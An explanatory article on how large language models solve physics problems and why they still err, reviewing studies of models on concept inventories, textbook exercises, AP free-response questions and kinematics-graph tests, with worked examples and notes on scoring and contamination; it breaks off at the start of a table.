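# Why language models get better at physics problems and still make odd errors

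## What a physics problem demands and how a language model answers it

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. After developers train it on an enormous collection of books, articles and web pages, it can answer questions, write code and work through calculations. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, made such models familiar to the public, and physics teachers soon began giving the models their students' tests. Physics problems are good tests for these models because a typical problem mixes ordinary language with a diagram and some mathematics, anyone competent can usually check the answer, and education researchers have spent decades recording how students go wrong.

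### The steps of a physics problem

A short physics problem might describe a car moving at 20 metres per second when the driver notices a fallen tree 70 metres ahead. A graph beside the text shows the car's speed from that moment on. The line stays level at 20 m/s for one second, then falls in a straight line to zero at five seconds. How far from the tree does the car stop?

A solver first has to read the text and the picture. The text gives the 70 metres, but only the graph gives the two times. Someone who places the corner of the line at two seconds instead of one will conclude that the car just touches the tree, even if they do everything else correctly.

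The solver then chooses an idealised model. This model treats the car as a point on a straight line, ignores wind, and divides the motion into a stretch at constant speed, while the driver reacts, and a stretch of steady braking. Pearson, the publisher of Knight's textbook *Physics for Scientists and Engineers*, splits the motion the same way in its guide to a similar exercise. According to *Problem Solving and the Use of Math in Physics Courses*, much of the art of physics lies in deciding what to keep, what to ignore, and what to ignore at first and correct later.

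At constant speed, distance is speed times time. A car braking from speed v with constant deceleration a stops in a distance of v²/2a. The second formula holds only while the deceleration is constant, so the solver must check where it applies. A careless solver might treat all five seconds as steady braking, take the average speed of 10 m/s, and get 50 metres. The arithmetic is correct, but the law doesn't apply to the first second. Some physics teachers mark this check separately. Under the marking scheme in *Identifying Differences In Diagnostic Skills Between Physics Students* (2016), a student who invokes conservation of energy should justify it by pointing out that only gravity and other conservative forces do work.

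The calculation is short. The car covers 20 × 1 = 20 metres before the brakes act. It then loses 20 m/s in four seconds, a deceleration of 5 m/s², and travels another 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres, for a total of 60. That is plausible, because the car would travel 100 metres in five seconds at full speed and 50 metres in five seconds of steady braking to a stop. UCF's *Chapter 2 One-Dimensional Kinematics*, an online textbook chapter, includes this kind of check as the last of six steps, and rejects one answer because nobody could keep accelerating steadily for 100 seconds.

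The last step is easy to overlook. The problem is to find the distance from the tree, which is 70 − 60 = 10 metres. A solver who reports 60 has the wrong answer despite having done all the physics.

Researchers usually group these steps into fewer, broader phases. *Evaluating GPT- and Reasoning-based Large Language Models on Physics Olympiad Problems* (Tschisgale, Maus and colleagues, 2025) lists four: representing the problem in terms of physics, selecting a strategy, executing it, and evaluating the result. The literature it reviews treats the first two as the most important for success and the mathematics that follows as comparatively routine. The final answer alone does not show which phase failed, and it can even be correct when two mistakes cancel, so some researchers score each phase separately. *Analytic Framework for Students' Use of Mathematics in Upper-Division Physics* (2013)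 describes a rubric with separate marks for the description of the problem, the choice of physics, its application to the specific case, the mathematics, and the overall logical progression.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model handles text as tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. Given a question, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary to come next. The software picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. In the notation of Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, a textbook on models that handle images, the probability of a whole text is a product:

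p(t₁, …, tₙ) = p(t₁) × p(t₂ | t₁) × … × p(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. A setting called temperature controls how far the model's choice of token may stray from the most likely one. Because the choice is partly random, the same question can get different answers.

The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two broad stages in which developers set them. In pre-training, the model processes vast amounts of text, and its weights shift to capture the patterns in that text. Post-training then refines the model, partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that pass some check.

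This procedure has no separate step for idealising a car or checking that a law applies. When those steps appear in a solution, it is because training has made such text likely. An early chat model that began its reply with "10 metres" had to work out the number using only the computation that goes into a few tokens. A model that writes out intermediate steps can reuse their results. Once it has written "reaction distance: 20 m", that text is part of the input for everything it computes next, so it can use the number without deriving it again. An early misreading also stays in the text and can cause later errors.

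Reasoning models are language models that developers have trained to write such steps, often at great length, before they answer. These steps, called a chain of thought, allow a model to try one approach, drop it and try another, but they can also become repetitive or go off topic. Many of these models have a setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much work they do before answering. Tschisgale and colleagues point out that describing this text as "reasoning" is a human interpretation, since the process that produces it is quite different from human reasoning.

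*Symbolic or Numerical?* (Dan, Cai and Wang, 2025) distinguishes solutions that put in the numbers at once from those that keep the symbols until the end. For the car, the first style gives 20, then 40, then 60. The second starts with a formula for the gap, D − vt − v²/2a, where D is the distance to the tree and t the reaction time. Deriving the formula is more work, but it allows checks that bare numbers do not, such as whether each term is a length and whether a slower reaction shrinks the gap.

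Models can also use tools. A code interpreter runs a program that the model has written and returns the output, which is added to the text as more tokens. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) uses "agent" for a language model together with the software that gives it access to tools, such as web search and scripts for numerical or symbolic work. A script makes the arithmetic reliable and can solve equations that nobody can solve by hand, but it offers much less protection against errors in the earlier steps. For example, if the model has wrongly written one steady braking into the program, the interpreter will still return 50 metres.

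Pictures need a further stage because a language model works on sequences of tokens. In the most common design, a separate network called a visual encoder cuts the image into small square patches and turns each into a list of numbers. The language model then processes these visual tokens along with the words of the question. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemma 3, a family of models from Google, divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches, then averages neighbouring patches to produce 256 visual tokens. Each token stands for a square 56 pixels wide. If the graph of the car's speed filled the image and its time axis ran to six seconds, one square would span more than a third of a second. The numbers in a token may still record where within the square the line bends, but the design does not guarantee it.

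Other systems first cut a large image into tiles. In the setup that *Text-Guided Semantic Image Encoder* (2025) describes as typical, the encoder processes each tile separately, so a curve in one tile and the axis label in the next are connected only inside the language model. The system can therefore misread a graph before it starts on the physics.

### Kinds of test

Four kinds of test recur in research on language models and physics, and they put weight on different steps.

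A concept inventory is a multiple-choice test of qualitative understanding. Researchers study how students interpret each question and build the wrong options, called distractors, from common student mistakes. The best known is the Force Concept Inventory of 1992, which covers Newtonian mechanics. A question in this style might ask whether a lorry or a small car exerts the larger force when they collide. The forces are equal by Newton's third law, yet many students who can recite that law choose the lorry. The question requires almost no calculation, and nearly all the difficulty lies in choosing the right idea and applying it consistently.

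Textbook exercises require more calculation. The situation is clearly described, the solver usually needs the laws taught in the chapter the exercise follows, and many exercises come with a figure. Olympiad problems, set in competitions for secondary-school students, also contain all the necessary information, but the solver must combine several concepts and form a less obvious picture of the situation. According to Tschisgale and colleagues, the organisers of the German Physics Olympiad try to set problems that students cannot answer with a web search or a few textbooks, and many of the problems never appear online.

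In a research calculation, the solver may first have to find the right equations. Chandra and colleagues collected 50 unpublished research calculations, and they estimate that a typical one would take a leading expert about a day or less without help from AI. One is to calculate the Page time, a turning point in the way information leaves a black hole, in a particular theoretical model. The solver is expected to find a paper that solves a similar problem in five dimensions and adapt its equations to four. The solver then writes a program to solve them, taking care at the end points, where the equations are difficult to handle, and extracts the answer. Even this is only a late part of research, since somebody has already decided what to calculate. Many problems physicists work on are less well defined and have no single correct answer.

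Most tests of language models use closed-ended problems, which have one definite final answer. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses "reference solution" for the answer that a test treats as correct and "worked solution" for a derivation of it. A grader is the program or model that compares a response with the reference solution. Dan and colleagues used a rule that accepts a number within 5% of the reference. Formulas are harder to compare because the same quantity can be written in different ways, such as 1/√2 and √2/2. One remedy is to use a second language model as the grader. Bralin and Rebello (2026) did this in *Assessing AI in Introductory Physics Problem Solving*. They took exercises from a standard textbook, used its answer key as the reference, and checked a sample of the marks themselves. Chandra and colleagues instead rewrote their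 questions so that every answer consisted of numbers. With any of these methods, a correct answer can be marked as an error.

Contamination is the presence of test questions, or their answers, in a model's training data. It can make a score meaningless as a measure of problem solving, because the model may reproduce an answer that it could not have worked out. The risk is greatest for problems from textbooks and old exams, since copies and solutions are all over the internet. The problem about the fallen tree and the 10 metres would be contamination if it appeared in the training data, but the formula for braking distance, v²/2a, would not, because learning it is like studying for an exam. Chandra and colleagues asked their contributors for answers that nobody could look up, and many contributors changed the parameters of a calculation they had recently published. The researchers still could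 not rule out leaks, because some contributors had used AI tools while solving their own problems.

### What repeated attempts reveal

Because a model's answers vary from run to run, careful testers ask it each question several times. They summarise the results as mean@k, the average accuracy over k attempts at each question, and pass@k, the share of questions that the model solves in at least one of k attempts.

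Suppose each attempt at a question succeeds independently with probability 0.6. The expected mean@4 is 0.6. All four attempts fail with probability 0.4⁴, or about 0.026, so pass@4 is 1 − 0.4⁴, or about 0.97. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) gives the general formula for pass@k as 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ for a question with success probability p, averaged over all questions. Mean@k is closer to the experience of a user who asks once. Pass@k measures how often at least one of k attempts is right, which is useful if somebody can recognise the right answer among them.

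Mean@4 and pass@4 are most informative together. Suppose a model has a mean@4 of 0.6 on a test of 100 questions. If it had a 0.6 chance of answering each question correctly, we would expect all four attempts to fail on only two or three questions, giving a pass@4 of about 0.97. If it always answered 60 questions correctly and never the other 40, its pass@4 would be 0.6. Pass@4 therefore helps distinguish a model that is unreliable on every question from one that consistently fails on a fixed set.

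A question that a model fails on every attempt deserves separate attention. An occasional failure suggests a slip, such as a dropped sign, and asking again or taking the most common of several answers will often correct it. Repetition does little when nearly every attempt fails, and if the attempts agree on one wrong answer, the most common answer will be wrong too. The model may have misread a picture or used a law that does not apply. The question may also be ambiguous, or the reference solution may be mistaken.

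A model can repeat the same error even when its attempts are independent. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) points out that the formula for pass@k assumes each attempt is an independent draw from the model's possible outputs. If 95% of those outputs rest on the same false assumption, most independent draws will repeat it. Four failures alone are weak evidence of a fixed gap, though, because a model with a 0.3 chance of answering a question correctly will still fail four times in a row about a quarter of the time. Telling a fixed gap from bad luck takes more attempts or a look at the written solutions.

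Current models can do calculations that would take a specialist a day, yet they also fail some questions that look easy, often in the same way each time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this uneven ability "jagged". The puzzle is why difficulty for people is not a good guide to difficulty for models.

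## Introductory mechanics, from the first ChatGPT tests to textbook exercises

### ChatGPT and the Force Concept Inventory in 2023

In January 2023, weeks after ChatGPT's release, Kortemeyer, a physicist at ETH Zurich, gave it the homework, programming exercises and exams from a first-year university course he had once taught. *Could an Artificial-Intelligence agent pass an introductory physics course?* (Kortemeyer, 2023) concluded that ChatGPT would have narrowly passed. He also gave it the Force Concept Inventory, describing the figures in words because ChatGPT could not take images. It scored 18 out of 30, or 60%, which physics education researchers treat as the threshold at which a student begins to reason in Newtonian terms.

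Most of the twelve items ChatGPT got wrong involved mistakes that beginners make. On four of them, its answers fitted an old idea that teachers call impetus, in which a push sends an object off in the direction of the push, whatever it was doing before, and the object returns to its former course when the push ends. On two others, ChatGPT said the acting object exerted a greater force than the passive one. When one skater shoves another who is standing still, for example, the two forces are equal by Newton's third law, and the masses determine which skater moves off faster. Yet ChatGPT correctly answered the question about a truck hitting a small car, the textbook case of the same law, so it could apply the law in its most familiar setting but not reliably elsewhere. Two further errors came from confusing one of the forces on an object with the net force.

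ChatGPT's error on one item was less like a student's. Two blocks slide to the right, and the question gives their positions every 0.2 seconds and asks whether they ever have the same speed. Block B covers 0.40 metres in each interval. Block A covers 0.20, then 0.30, 0.40, 0.50 and so on, so its speed must match B's at some moment in the third interval. ChatGPT was right to start by subtracting successive positions, but it wrote 0.30 instead of 0.40 for the third interval. It then found no interval in which the distances matched and answered that the speeds were never equal. Kortemeyer blames this last step, which is partly fair, because even with the wrong number A starts slower than B and ends faster, so their speeds must be equal at some point in between.

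ChatGPT was generally weak at arithmetic and made calculation errors in 25 of the 51 numerical homework problems. In a dialogue about an expanding gas, it reached the right expression for the volume, 65 × 3^(3/5), but evaluated it as 82 cubic metres instead of about 126. When asked to correct this, it gave 113 and then 191.

Scores rose sharply when GPT-4 came out in March 2023. In February, West (2023), in *AI and the FCI*, had given a modified Force Concept Inventory to GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT. He left out seven items because he could not put their figures fairly into words. GPT-3.5 answered 15 of the remaining 23 correctly, and GPT-4 answered 22 correctly. The median score in a class of 415 students whom West had taught was 56% on the full test at the end of term. GPT-4's one wrong answer, to a question about a box pushed across a floor, would have been right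 if air resistance mattered. When West added that air resistance was negligible, the model chose the correct option.

West also judged the explanations. Of GPT-3.5's 23, he found ten fully correct, five correct except for an unnecessary false statement, and eight not close to correct. One of those eight was about a ball swung in a circle on a rope that breaks while the ball is moving north. The correct answer is that the ball continues north in a straight line. GPT-3.5 wrote that the ball would leave along the tangent, which is true. It then wrote that the tangent pointed east and that gravity would bend the path to the west. GPT-4 wrote that the ball would keep going in the direction it was already moving. West found 20 of GPT-4's explanations fully correct and the other three nearly so.

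Omitting items could have inflated GPT-4's score, since Kortemeyer's ChatGPT had missed at least three of them. The omission seems not to have mattered much. By June, West was reporting a GPT-4 score of 28 out of 30, according to *Will AI chatbots replace physicists?* (Dacey, 2023).

### How far the early errors resembled students' errors

Wheeler and Scherr (2023), in *ChatGPT reflects student misconceptions in physics*, concluded that ChatGPT's answers were consistent with a sound grasp of theory, but that it often made errors when applying the theory to a given situation, many of them errors that students also make. In a web version of the study, *ChatGPT Reflects Student Misconceptions* (Wheeler, Scherr and Lovitt), ChatGPT averaged 51% on the Force Concept Inventory. It scored 88% on questions involving Newton's third law, 23% on kinematics (the description of motion) and 19% on the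 second law, though only four questions covered the second law.

A hockey puck provides the clearest case. The puck slides over frictionless ice at a steady speed and receives a sharp kick at right angles to its path. How fast does it move afterwards? If it was sliding at 3 m/s and the kick alone would have given it 4 m/s, the two velocities combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

√(3² + 4²) = 5 m/s

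ChatGPT added the speeds as plain numbers, which would give 7. Students do this too, and the sum is one of the wrong answer choices in the inventory. In another run, ChatGPT treated the kick as a force that kept acting and predicted that the puck would follow a curve.

The resemblance has limits, as a question about a rocket shows. A rocket drifts sideways through deep space, then fires its engine so that a constant thrust acts at right angles to its original motion. The thrust keeps the same direction, so the rocket gains speed in that direction while keeping its sideways speed. It therefore follows a parabola and keeps getting faster. In Wheeler and Scherr's test, ChatGPT wrote that the rocket would move in a circle at constant speed. In West's test, GPT-3.5 also described a circle but with increasing speed, and so picked the right option. West doubted that many first-year students imagine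 a circle here, although 57% of his own class got the question wrong. He suspected that the model described a circle because text about forces at right angles to motion is so often about circular motion. Wheeler and colleagues similarly suggest that the model answered a more common type of question, about rockets in orbit.

The model's errors partly overlapped with students' errors, but the same wrong answer can have different causes. A student who thinks the truck pushes harder usually has an intuition that bigger objects exert more force. The model learned from a large body of text, some of it written by people with that intuition. The overlap also shrank quickly. When West asked GPT-4 to answer as a novice who had never studied physics, it kept choosing the correct options, and it matched the students' actual wrong answers less often than random guessing would have.

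### The teddy bear at the top of its flight

In late 2022, the physics educators Gregorcic and Pendrill asked ChatGPT what acceleration a teddy bear thrown into the air has at its highest point. *ChatGPT and the frustrated Socrates* (2023) describes the conversation that followed.

The bear's acceleration at the top is g downwards, though zero is a tempting answer because the bear is momentarily at rest. Acceleration is the rate at which velocity changes, and the velocity is changing at the top exactly as it was on the way up. If upwards is positive, the bear's velocity is 0.98 m/s a tenth of a second before the top and −0.98 m/s a tenth of a second after. That is a change of −1.96 m/s in 0.2 seconds, or an acceleration of −9.8 m/s². A shorter interval gives the same figure, because the graph of v = v₀ − gt is a straight line, with the same slope at zero velocity as everywhere else.

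Analyzing the forces gives the same result. Gravity pulls on the bear with a force mg, and dividing by its mass m gives an acceleration of g. If the bear went straight up, air resistance makes no difference at the top, because the bear is motionless there and meets none. If its velocity and acceleration were both zero and no force acted on it, the bear would stay at that height.

ChatGPT's replies were fluent but often contradicted each other. Gregorcic and Pendrill tried to resolve the contradictions through Socratic dialogue, in which a teacher asks leading questions instead of giving the answer. This had little success, and the model mostly produced new errors in the same confident tone. They concluded that it was not useful as a tutor or for cheating, but that it produced wrong answers quite reliably, and teachers could use these to practise marking.

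Gregorcic, Polverini and Sarlah (2024), in *ChatGPT as a tool for honing teachers' Socratic dialogue skills*, returned to the question with GPT-4, which answered correctly ten times out of ten. They then asked it to describe the graph of velocity against time for a ball that falls, bounces and returns to its starting height. The physics is the same as for the bear's flight, except for the bounce. Gravity is the only force while the ball is in the air, so the line slopes downwards at −g both before and after the bounce, with a jump from negative to positive velocity in between. GPT-4 wrote that the slope after the bounce was positive. When the researchers pointed out that the velocity could then never fall to zero, it corrected itself, but when they next asked it to compare the two slopes, it again described the second as positive.

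Gregorcic and colleagues note that students also relapse in this way. For judging a model, it matters more that ten correct answers about the bear did not guarantee a correct answer about the ball, even though the same fact answers both questions.

### GPT-4o on 54 inventories

The early studies described figures in words. Two years later, Kortemeyer, Babayeva and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Performance of a Multimodal Artificial Intelligence System*, gave the August 2024 version of GPT-4o screenshots of the questions as a student would see them on paper. They used 54 concept inventories in 35 languages, on subjects including mechanics, electricity, optics and quantum physics, and submitted each screenshot three times.

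GPT-4o averaged 71% in English. Across all languages, it beat the published averages for undergraduates after instruction in about 69% of the available comparisons. Its strongest subject was thermodynamics, at 85%, and its weakest was laboratory skills, at 35%. On two inventories that depend heavily on drawings, one on ray optics and one on the shapes of quantum wave functions, it scored close to chance. Language also affected its scores. On the Force Concept Inventory, it scored 74% in Portuguese but 20% in Punjabi, which is what random choice among five options would give.

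Even the Portuguese score is well below GPT-4's 28 out of 30 from 2023. Translation may account for some of the gap, but pictures probably account for more. Across all the inventories, GPT-4o correctly answered 81% of text-only questions, 79% of those with a picture it did not need, and only 49% of those that required the picture. Kortemeyer and West had described the pictures in words for the earlier models, so those models did not have to interpret images.

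When GPT-4o got a question wrong in all three attempts, it gave the same wrong answer each time in 53% of cases. Random picks among four wrong options would all match only about 6% of the time (1/4 × 1/4). GPT-4o also tended to miss the same questions in other languages. It answered the translated versions correctly 18% of the time when all three English attempts had failed, compared with 82% when all three had succeeded.

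Kortemeyer and colleagues did not check whether the wrong answers GPT-4o repeated were also the ones students chose most often. They suspect that GPT-4o's errors differ from students' errors, because it often has trouble reading images, which is unusual among students.

### Textbook exercises

By 2025 reasoning models could solve most end-of-chapter problems, at least those without pictures. In *AI Reasoning Models for Problem Solving in Physics*, Bralin and Rebello (2025) took 408 text-only problems from the first volume of Halliday and Resnick's *Fundamentals of Physics*, which covers mechanics, waves and heat. They had o3-mini, which OpenAI released in January 2025, attempt each problem five times, and counted it as solved only if all five answers matched the book's. The model solved 384, or 94%.

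Getting all five attempts right is a demanding standard. If every problem had the same chance p of a correct answer on each attempt, the chance of five correct answers would be p⁵, and p would have to be almost 99% to give 94%. The first fourteen chapters cover mechanics, and eight of them had scores of 100%. Results were worse for waves, with 76% on the second of two chapters, and for the chapter on entropy, with 88%. Bralin and Rebello suggest heavier calculation and less material on the internet as reasons.

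One of the 24 failures is a problem about a particle moving anticlockwise round a circle at constant speed. At 2 seconds its acceleration is (6, 4) m/s², meaning 6 to the right and 4 upwards, and at 5 seconds it is (4, −6) m/s². The particle makes less than one full turn between these times, and the task is to find the radius of the circle.

The acceleration of such a particle always points to the centre, so the arrow turns at the same rate as the particle. The two arrows are at right angles, because 6 × 4 + 4 × (−6) = 0. The particle has therefore made either a quarter turn or three quarters of one. The first arrow points up and to the right and the second points down and to the right. Going anticlockwise from one to the other takes the long way round, three quarters of a turn. Three seconds is then three quarters of the period, so the period T is 4 seconds. The size of the acceleration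 is √(6² + 4²), about 7.2 m/s², and

r = aT²/4π² ≈ 7.2 × 16/39.5 ≈ 2.9 metres

The model's solution covered only the quarter turn, which makes the period 12 seconds and the radius about 26 metres, nine times too large. Every formula in such a solution is correct, and the error comes from leaving out an alternative.

Arithmetic errors had become rare but still occurred. In a problem about two colliding neutron stars, o3-mini correctly arrived at the square root of 3.335 × 10¹⁴ but evaluated it as 5.78 × 10⁵ instead of about 1.83 × 10⁷. A third failure may be due to the problem's wording, which gives an initial "gauge" pressure, measured relative to the atmosphere, and then a second pressure without saying which kind it is. In four attempts, the model took the second figure as the full pressure and its answer agreed with the book's 5.6 kilojoules, but in one it took the figure as another gauge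 pressure and got 1.8 joules.

In their 2026 study, Bralin and Rebello tested o4-mini, an April 2025 model that accepts images, on 1,203 problems from both volumes of the book. The model again had five attempts at each problem, but this time they averaged the results. Overall accuracy was 90%, with 96% on text-only problems and 79% on those with pictures. The 96% is not necessarily an improvement on o3-mini's 94%, because a problem solved in four of five attempts counts as 0.8 in the average but would have counted as zero in the earlier study.

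Average accuracy varied little across broad areas of physics, from 87% in optics and electromagnetic waves to 93% in thermodynamics. Pictures made a much bigger difference. In the chapter on motion along a straight line, o4-mini solved all 25 text-only problems on every attempt but averaged 46% on the 10 with pictures, even though both groups involve the same laws. Accuracy also fell with difficulty, from 94% on problems the book marks as easy to 88% on medium ones and 84% on hard ones.

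The study does not sort the mistakes into types, and some may be grading errors. Bralin and Rebello checked 600 of the marks GPT-5 gave and found 14 wrong, or 2.3%. That error rate hardly affects the result for pictures, but it is not negligible for the text-only problems, where o4-mini was marked wrong on 4% of attempts.

### AP Physics free-response questions

Free-response exams let graders assess more than a final number. American secondary-school students take Advanced Placement (AP) exams for university credit. *How Well Do AI Systems Solve AP Physics?* (Paul, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) used the free-response questions from the two algebra-based AP Physics exams from 2015 to 2025, excluding 2020. In late 2025, the researchers gave these questions to four models released earlier that year: DeepSeek R1, Claude 4.0 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and ChatGPT 4.1 mini. Three physicists marked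 the answers using the official scoring guidelines. Average scores ranged from 82% to 92%.

Scores on individual exams varied widely around the averages. Every model scored at least 97% on the 2021 mechanics-based Physics 1 exam, but none reached 77% on the 2017 exam. Paul and colleagues group the recurring errors into six kinds: misread diagrams, misread or badly described graphs, wrong directions for forces and fields, explanations that left out part of the physics, misunderstood circuits, and misuse of the right-hand rule, which gives directions in magnetism.

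In a 2017 exam question, two blocks slide down frictionless curved ramps of equal height but different shape, leave a table and fall to the floor. Several answers said the blocks would land together because they leave the table at the same height, but that accounts only for the fall. By conservation of energy, both blocks leave with the same speed, √(2gh) for a ramp of height h, but they need not leave at the same time. For a straight ramp at angle θ, the acceleration is g sin θ and the length is h/sin θ, so the descent takes √(2h/g)/sin θ. It takes 1.7 times as long at 30 degrees as at 60. On the curved ramps in the exam, the block that meets the steep part first gains speed earlier and reaches the edge sooner.

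A 2018 question similar to the teddy bear problem shows a wave on a string, with a painted dot at the lowest point of its motion. The task is to say which way the dot is accelerating. The dot is momentarily at rest, but the string is pulling it back towards the middle, so its acceleration points upwards. All four models got this wrong. Paul and colleagues attribute the error to misreading the diagram. They may be right, but the written answers would look much the same if the models had read the diagram correctly and applied the wrong idea.

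### How much contamination could explain

All these tests use old questions, except for the newest AP papers, so some of the improvement might come from models having seen the answers. Researchers suspected this from the start. Kortemeyer rewrote the last question of the Force Concept Inventory with a different scenario and reordered options, and ChatGPT still answered it correctly. That is reassuring, but it is only one question. West searched the public index of Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages that supplied much of the training text, for the sites he knew of that might hold solutions, and did not find them. The inventory's owners try to keep it off the open web, and any answers that do appear there are usually separate from the questions.

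This makes simple recall an unlikely explanation for the jump from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in 2023. Recall is harder to rule out for later models, because West's freely available paper prints several of the questions with correct answers and explanations. Kortemeyer and colleagues accept that GPT-4o may have been trained on the Force Concept Inventory, though they think this is less likely for the more obscure of their 54 inventories.

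The textbook scores are the most likely to be inflated by memorised answers, and Bralin and Rebello say that high accuracy should be expected if the training data contained enough problems of this kind. But memorisation cannot fully explain the scores, because it should also help with problems that include figures. Those problems can be identified from their wording too, and their solutions circulate together with those for text-only problems. Yet within a single chapter, o4-mini scored 100% on text-only problems and 46% on problems with figures.

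The dates of the AP exams offer a rough check on whether the models had memorized the answers. The College Board publishes each year's questions with scoring guidelines, so the 2017 and 2022 papers had been online for years, but they were among the hardest for all four models. DeepSeek R1 and ChatGPT 4.1 mini both came out before students sat the 2025 exams. On that year's Physics 1 paper, DeepSeek scored 97.7% and ChatGPT scored 73%, its lowest on any Physics 1 paper. But ChatGPT's 2025 Physics 2 score was its highest, at 97.7%. Two new exams are too few to separate memory from skill, particularly when difficulty varies so much from year to year. A concept test that no model could have seen is a better check, and researchers have since tried one on relative motion.

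## Reading graphs of motion

In the textbook exercises, o4-mini was weakest on problems with pictures, and many pictures in the study of motion are graphs. Researchers have tested language models on such graphs since October 2023, when ChatGPT first accepted images. They have repeated one of the tests often enough to compare how several models did on individual questions.

### Value, slope, area and curvature

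A kinematics graph plots an object's position, velocity or acceleration against time. The height of the line gives the value at a given moment. The slope shows how fast the plotted quantity is changing, so it gives velocity on a position graph and acceleration on a velocity graph. The area between the line and the time axis gives the change in position on a velocity graph and the change in velocity on an acceleration graph. Curvature matters mostly on position graphs, where a line that bends upwards means positive acceleration and a straight line means constant velocity.

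The same shape can therefore mean different things on different graphs. A horizontal line shows an object at rest on a position graph, but steady motion on a velocity graph unless the line lies at zero.

Consider a lift that starts from rest. Its velocity rises in a straight line that passes through 4 m/s at 3 seconds, reaches 5 m/s at about 3.75 seconds, and then stays level. How far does the lift travel in the first three seconds? The value at 3 seconds is 4 m/s, and the slope is 4/3, or about 1.33 m/s². The distance is the area of a triangle:

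½ × 3 × 4 = 6 metres

The position graph for these three seconds would bend upwards, because the lift is gaining speed.

Now suppose a reader thinks the line reaches 4 m/s at 2 seconds and levels off there. The reader would still find the area under the line, adding a triangle of ½ × 2 × 4 = 4 metres and a rectangle of 1 × 4 = 4 metres to get 8 metres. Every step after the misreading is correct, so checking the calculation would not reveal the mistake. ChatGPT made this error in 2023.

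### The Test of Understanding Graphs in Kinematics

The lift question comes from the Test of Understanding Graphs in Kinematics (TUG-K), a concept inventory. *Testing student interpretation of kinematics graphs* (Beichner, 1994) introduced the test with 21 items. The latest version, released in 2017, has 26, according to PhysPort, a website that distributes physics tests to teachers. The answer to an item may be a number, a description of the motion, or a second graph that matches the first.

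Many students confuse the slope of a line with its height. Others treat the graph as a picture, so their velocity graph for a bicycle ride over hills looks like the hills. Among the wrong options in the lift question, 4.0 metres has the same number as the velocity, 1.33 matches the slope, and 12 is what a student gets by forgetting the half in the formula for a triangle's area. Beichner gave the test to 524 students who had already studied the topic, and they averaged 40%.

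He had planned to include questions on reading the coordinates of a point, but dropped them after a pilot study because nearly all students could do it. The finished test therefore has no separate questions on the skill that gave the first models the most trouble, although its questions depend on that skill.

### GPT-4 and its successors

In *Performance of ChatGPT on the Test of Understanding Graphs in Kinematics*, Polverini and Gregorcic (2023) gave ChatGPT-4 a screenshot of each test item 60 times, always in a new conversation and with no further instructions. The model averaged 41.7%, close to the 47% average of 471 students taking a high-school-level course.

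Although the averages were similar, ChatGPT was almost always right or almost always wrong on many more items than the students were as a group. It got the lift question right in 10% of attempts, and in 83% it chose none of the options, typically because the distance it had calculated was not among them. Among the students, 39% were right and 28% chose 12 metres.

Polverini and Gregorcic then marked 780 of the written answers twice, once for the physics and mathematics and once for the description of the graph. The reasoning was correct in 69.7% of answers, but the description was correct in only 30.9%, even though they marked reasoning more strictly. Nearly half of all answers combined correct reasoning with a faulty or missing description. *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026) reports the same combination for drawings of physical scenes.

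ChatGPT could also choose the correct option after misreading the graph. In one question about acceleration, the velocity rises from 25 to 35 m/s in ten seconds, which gives 1.0 m/s². ChatGPT read the values as 30 and 38 m/s, calculated 0.8 m/s², and chose 1.0 because it was the nearest option.

To test whether the images caused the errors, the researchers replaced the lift graph with a description in words, including the coordinates of the main points. ChatGPT then answered correctly in all 60 attempts. This is good evidence that it could do the physics in that question, but they tested only one question, and the person who wrote the description had already done the hard part, which was reading the graph.

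Some failures came from reasoning rather than vision. On an item where the velocity graph is a horizontal line, ChatGPT correctly described the velocity as constant but usually failed to conclude that the position was increasing uniformly. It answered correctly 5% of the time, while 70% of students got the item right. On item 24, where the velocity decreases linearly, ChatGPT typically recognized that the object was slowing at a constant rate, but then chose the option in which the acceleration was decreasing. It got this item right in one of 60 attempts. Students also chose that wrong option most often.

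A follow-up, *Evaluating vision-capable chatbots in interpreting kinematics graphs* (Polverini and Gregorcic, 2024), compared eight chatbots. ChatGPT-4 had barely improved by April 2024, when it scored 42.4%, but GPT-4o scored 58.6% in May. A code interpreter did not help ChatGPT-4, partly because the calculations often used values that the model had misread.

Tufino (2026) notes that the TUG-K and its answers have been online for years, so the models may have trained on them. In the follow-up, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot sometimes linked to a scan of the whole test with the correct answers marked. Yet Copilot scored 25.8% and the two Gemini chatbots scored below 20%, about what guessing would give. The answers evidently didn't help those models much, though later models may have learned more from them.

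By mid-2025 the best models were well ahead of GPT-4o. In *Multimodal large language models and physics visual tasks*, Polverini and Gregorcic (2025) tested 15 models ten times on each item. OpenAI's o3 scored 88.5% on the TUG-K, Gemini 2.5 Pro 84.2%, GPT-4.1 73.1% and a later version of GPT-4o 50.4%. Written reasoning probably accounts for only part of the gain, since Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 80.8% with its reasoning mode on and 75.8% with it off. Success with graphs did not carry over to every kind of picture, as o3 scored 45.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 51.5% on a test of ray optics.

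### GPT-5 and the puzzle of item 14

*AI is ready, but are the students?* (Stone, Zhang and Utter, November 2026) reports a repeat of the original study with GPT-5, done to find out whether the model was accurate enough to help students in class. The researchers presented each item 60 times, in separate conversations with memory turned off. GPT-5 averaged 84% correct, compared with 43% for the earlier model by the researchers' figures, and it answered 15 of the 26 items correctly every time.

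GPT-5 got perfect scores on those 15 items, so it must have averaged about 62% on the other 11, which means it was still unreliable on a good part of the test. The score on item 24 rose from 1.6% to 100%, but the score on item 14 fell from 81.6% to 40%. With 60 attempts each time, item 14 went from 49 correct answers to 24, a drop far too large to put down to chance.

The two studies by Polverini and Gregorcic show what happened in between:

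| Model and date | Whole test | Item 14 | Item 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
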